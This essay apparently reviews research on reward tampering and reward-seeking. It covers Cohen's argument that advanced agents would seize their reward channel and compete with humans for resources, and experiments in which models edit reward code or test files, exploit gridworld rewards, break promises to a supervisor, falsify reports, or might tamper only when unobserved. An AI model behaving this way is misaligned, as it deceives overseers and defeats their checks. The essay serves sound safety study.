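*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably interfere with how its reward is provided. Cohen explained the argument on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

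The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always matched, so the evidence fits both explanations equally well. If the agent puts a card reading 1 in front of the camera while the box reads 0.6, it receives a reward of 1. This refutes the first explanation, which is the one its designers had in mind. No observation can refute the second, because the agent only learns the number that reaches it.

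Cohen's argument needs six premises.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out thinking the box explanation vastly more plausible than the camera explanation.
4. Testing the explanations costs it little.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control over its reward.
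6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible.

An agent that meets these conditions would test the explanations, then secure the camera against anyone who might interfere. It could always make its reward slightly safer by using more resources, so people would eventually have to compete with it for the energy they need to grow food.

A calculation shows how the second, third and fourth premises work together. Suppose the agent earns 0.8 points per step honestly, could earn 1 with the card in place, and loses 1 point by testing instead of working. If it gives the camera explanation a probability of 1%, the expected gain from the test is 0.002 points for each remaining step, so testing is worthwhile once more than 500 steps remain. An agent that counts only its next five rewards would not run the test. Neither would one that gave the camera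 explanation a probability of one in a billion, unless it had more than five billion steps left.

Cohen thinks a chess program resembles this last agent. "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler explanation of its reward than one involving a planet, a computer and a simulated game. But an agent that works in the real world already has to understand computers and cameras, so the camera explanation adds little complexity.

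Developers might occasionally cover the camera themselves and press a button to tell the agent that those rewards do not count. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera records unless someone presses the button. Cohen thinks it is worth studying whether enough such complications could make the camera explanation too implausible for the agent to consider.

### Does reward become the model's goal?

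In a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner argued that training shapes a model without necessarily making reward its goal. A model can reliably choose actions that earn reward without having a concept of reward. Cohen's interviewer illustrated the idea with dogs. A dog trained with treats may come to want treats and raid the cupboard. If a breeder instead selects the dogs that perform a trick best, later generations may perform it very well without learning that the breeder selected for it.

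Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their goal, which seems to support Turner's view. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that people actually lead. It has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a model of the world, however, could generate imaginary cases in which an old habit stops working and train the agent on those.

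Cohen's main reply is about agents that have to learn new goals as they work. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another needs some observation, such as the score, to find out what counts as success in each. It can then interfere with that observation, whether or not the observation is called reward. He also finds it hard to believe that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to.

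The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Cohen accepts that a chess program may simply "want" to win at chess, but he regards this as another way of saying that it believes reward comes only from winning. His reply is strongest for an agent that continues to receive feedback and adjusts its goals to it, and weaker for a model that receives no reward after training, although he expects such models to be less useful for some tasks.

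If Cohen is right, removing only some incentives to tamper may achieve little, because the agent will look for those that remain. Using the card is input tampering, which current-reward evaluation would not prevent. Myopia would help, because experiments would take up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. But Cohen warns that an agent maximising its reward over the next hour might have time to break the clock that ends the hour.

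Decoupled approval would prevent training from reinforcing the card trick, because a card reading 1 gives every query the same score. But if a model had already learned to pursue high scores for their own sake, it would still have a reason to put up the card, because doing so would raise the scores it sees.

If Turner is right, the behaviour that training reinforces matters more than what an ideal reward maximiser would do. Decoupled approval and MCVL would be useful even for a model with no concept of reward, because both aim to keep accidental tampering from becoming a habit. But they would not ensure that the model's aims matched the evaluator's, since the model could learn some other habit that she happened to approve of.

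### From flattery to tampering

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues classify exploits by what the model takes advantage of. Flattery exploits a surface feature that evaluators tend to like, while rewriting a test or tampering with a reward changes the environment where the evaluation takes place. They suggest that training on mild shortcuts can teach a model a more general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task.

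An early experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues, in 2024, gave some support to this idea. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could exploit, starting with political flattery, and then gave it access for the first time to the code that calculated its reward. The model edited the code in a small fraction of trials.

Neither design would have addressed the flattery, which exploits an evaluator's mistakes without corrupting her feedback. If a model that learns to exploit evaluators' honest mistakes can later apply the same strategy to the feedback channel, then protecting the channel is not enough to prevent tampering.

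In their 2024 experiments with simulated users who rewarded harmful advice, Williams and colleagues also found that the model learned to manipulate susceptible users even when they were a small minority, while behaving well towards most others. Decoupling would have helped if following the advice had made users rate every answer more highly by the same amount. If following the advice made them favour encouraging answers in particular, giving encouragement would be a self-aggrandising action. If susceptible users wanted encouragement from the start, the model could exploit their ratings without corrupting anything.

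### Language models in safety gridworlds

Denison's model had learned from tasks chosen to be exploitable. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested whether similar failures appear without such training. They converted older gridworlds, including the boat race, Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering, into text. Their prompts showed each model the grid and its available actions but did not explain the goal or the rewards. They first tested four existing models without further training, over 100 episodes each.

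Tomato Watering, with its deceptive bucket, is the closest of these tasks to tampering. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points of observed reward but only 3.4 on the hidden measure of task performance. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.0 on both. Çağatan and Zhao consider GPT-5-mini's result consistent with exploiting the bucket, but it is weak evidence that the model aimed to tamper. The highest possible observed reward was about 55, so GPT-5-mini fell far short of fully exploiting the bucket.

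A good score can be just as misleading. In a gridworld with an interruption tile, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on the hidden measure because it did not try to avoid being shut down. But its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile and, after the interruption, concluded that it must have picked up the object.

Some of the failures occurred because the model did not know the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without that instruction.

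The researchers then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) in four of the gridworlds. The training method compared groups of four attempts and reinforced those with above-average reward. Before training, all the models scored near the bottom and showed no comparable gap between observed and hidden reward. In the boat race, the two largest models learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which earned about 22 points of observed reward and almost no hidden reward. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 points of observed reward and 25 of hidden reward, because it took the forbidden shortcut.

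The models found these strategies quickly and then stopped exploring. More detailed credit for individual steps, a longer record of past moves, and prompts that encouraged exploration did not change the outcome. Rewarding randomness in the models' choices had little effect when the reward was small and made the models incoherent when it was large.

Neither design was among the remedies, and neither could have fixed the flawed reward in the boat race. In Absent Supervisor, an MCVL agent might have rejected the unpunished shortcut, as the small networks did in earlier tests, but it would still have had to find the longer route, which the language models hardly ever tried. The Tomato Watering experiment included no training, so it cannot show whether rewards would have taught the models to use the bucket.

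### Testing whether a model follows its grader

These scores don't show what a model is trying to do, because a model that shares its developers' aims and one that seeks high scores will behave alike as long as the grader, the process that scores the model's outputs, rewards what the developers want. To tell these models apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

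Researchers made two copies of each model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were swapped. The documents described the preferences but never a model acting on them. If each copy wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader over users.

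Reversing the preferences was necessary because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users shared its preferences. Højmark and colleagues used training documents instead of a prompt partly because a capable model might recognise a prompt as a test.

To check the method, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. That model had already favoured the grader before this training, and the researchers thought it had learned its new role poorly.

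They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more strongly when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The models' behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

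Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
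|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief that the grader rewarded finishing about doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and raised them nearly 70-fold in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

These results count against the view that trained models never pursue reward. They are compatible with Turner's narrower claim that a model can earn reward without pursuing it. The early version of o3 behaved in a way that depended much less on its beliefs about the grader. The test doesn't show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The evidence of growth comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

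Højmark and colleagues also review evidence from models' internal representations. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so it was using information about the grader to earn reward.

### What secure feedback would leave unsolved

Following a grader's preferences can develop alongside tampering, though it is not itself tampering. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks scored by automatic tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, believing that the grader preferred a certain way of writing loops shifted the first model's choices by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before that training. For the second model, the shift rose from 2 points to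 15. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than editing them.

Editing the tests is feedback tampering, and either design could have removed the reward for it. Developers could apply the idea behind current-reward evaluation by scoring each program with a saved copy of the original tests. With decoupled approval, a successful edit could not raise its own score. But the model might still learn to write programs that handle only the tested cases, and so continue to pursue a high score instead of serving the user.

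Neither design would prevent the broken promises. If the grader really rewards finishing the task, a model that lies to finish it earns its score without tampering with the feedback. Decoupled approval from that grader would also reinforce the lie. An evaluator who values honesty would reinforce keeping the promise, but the model might learn to keep promises only when it expected the evaluator to approve.

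Secure feedback therefore doesn't remove the incentive to predict the evaluator's judgments, and training cannot penalise a model for predicting them correctly. A model trained with decoupled approval might avoid tampering because the evaluator disapproves of it, then tamper when it believes nobody will judge its actions. Observing the model under supervision would not reveal this.

Researchers could test for reward-seeking by making one copy of the model believe that the evaluator approves of tampering and another believe that she objects to it. If only the first copy tampered, the model's restraint would depend on her disapproval. The test may stop working on more capable models, which might notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide how they would otherwise act. Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Çağatan and Zhao trained a model with decoupled approval or current-reward evaluation,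 so their results do not show whether either design makes reward-seeking more or less likely.
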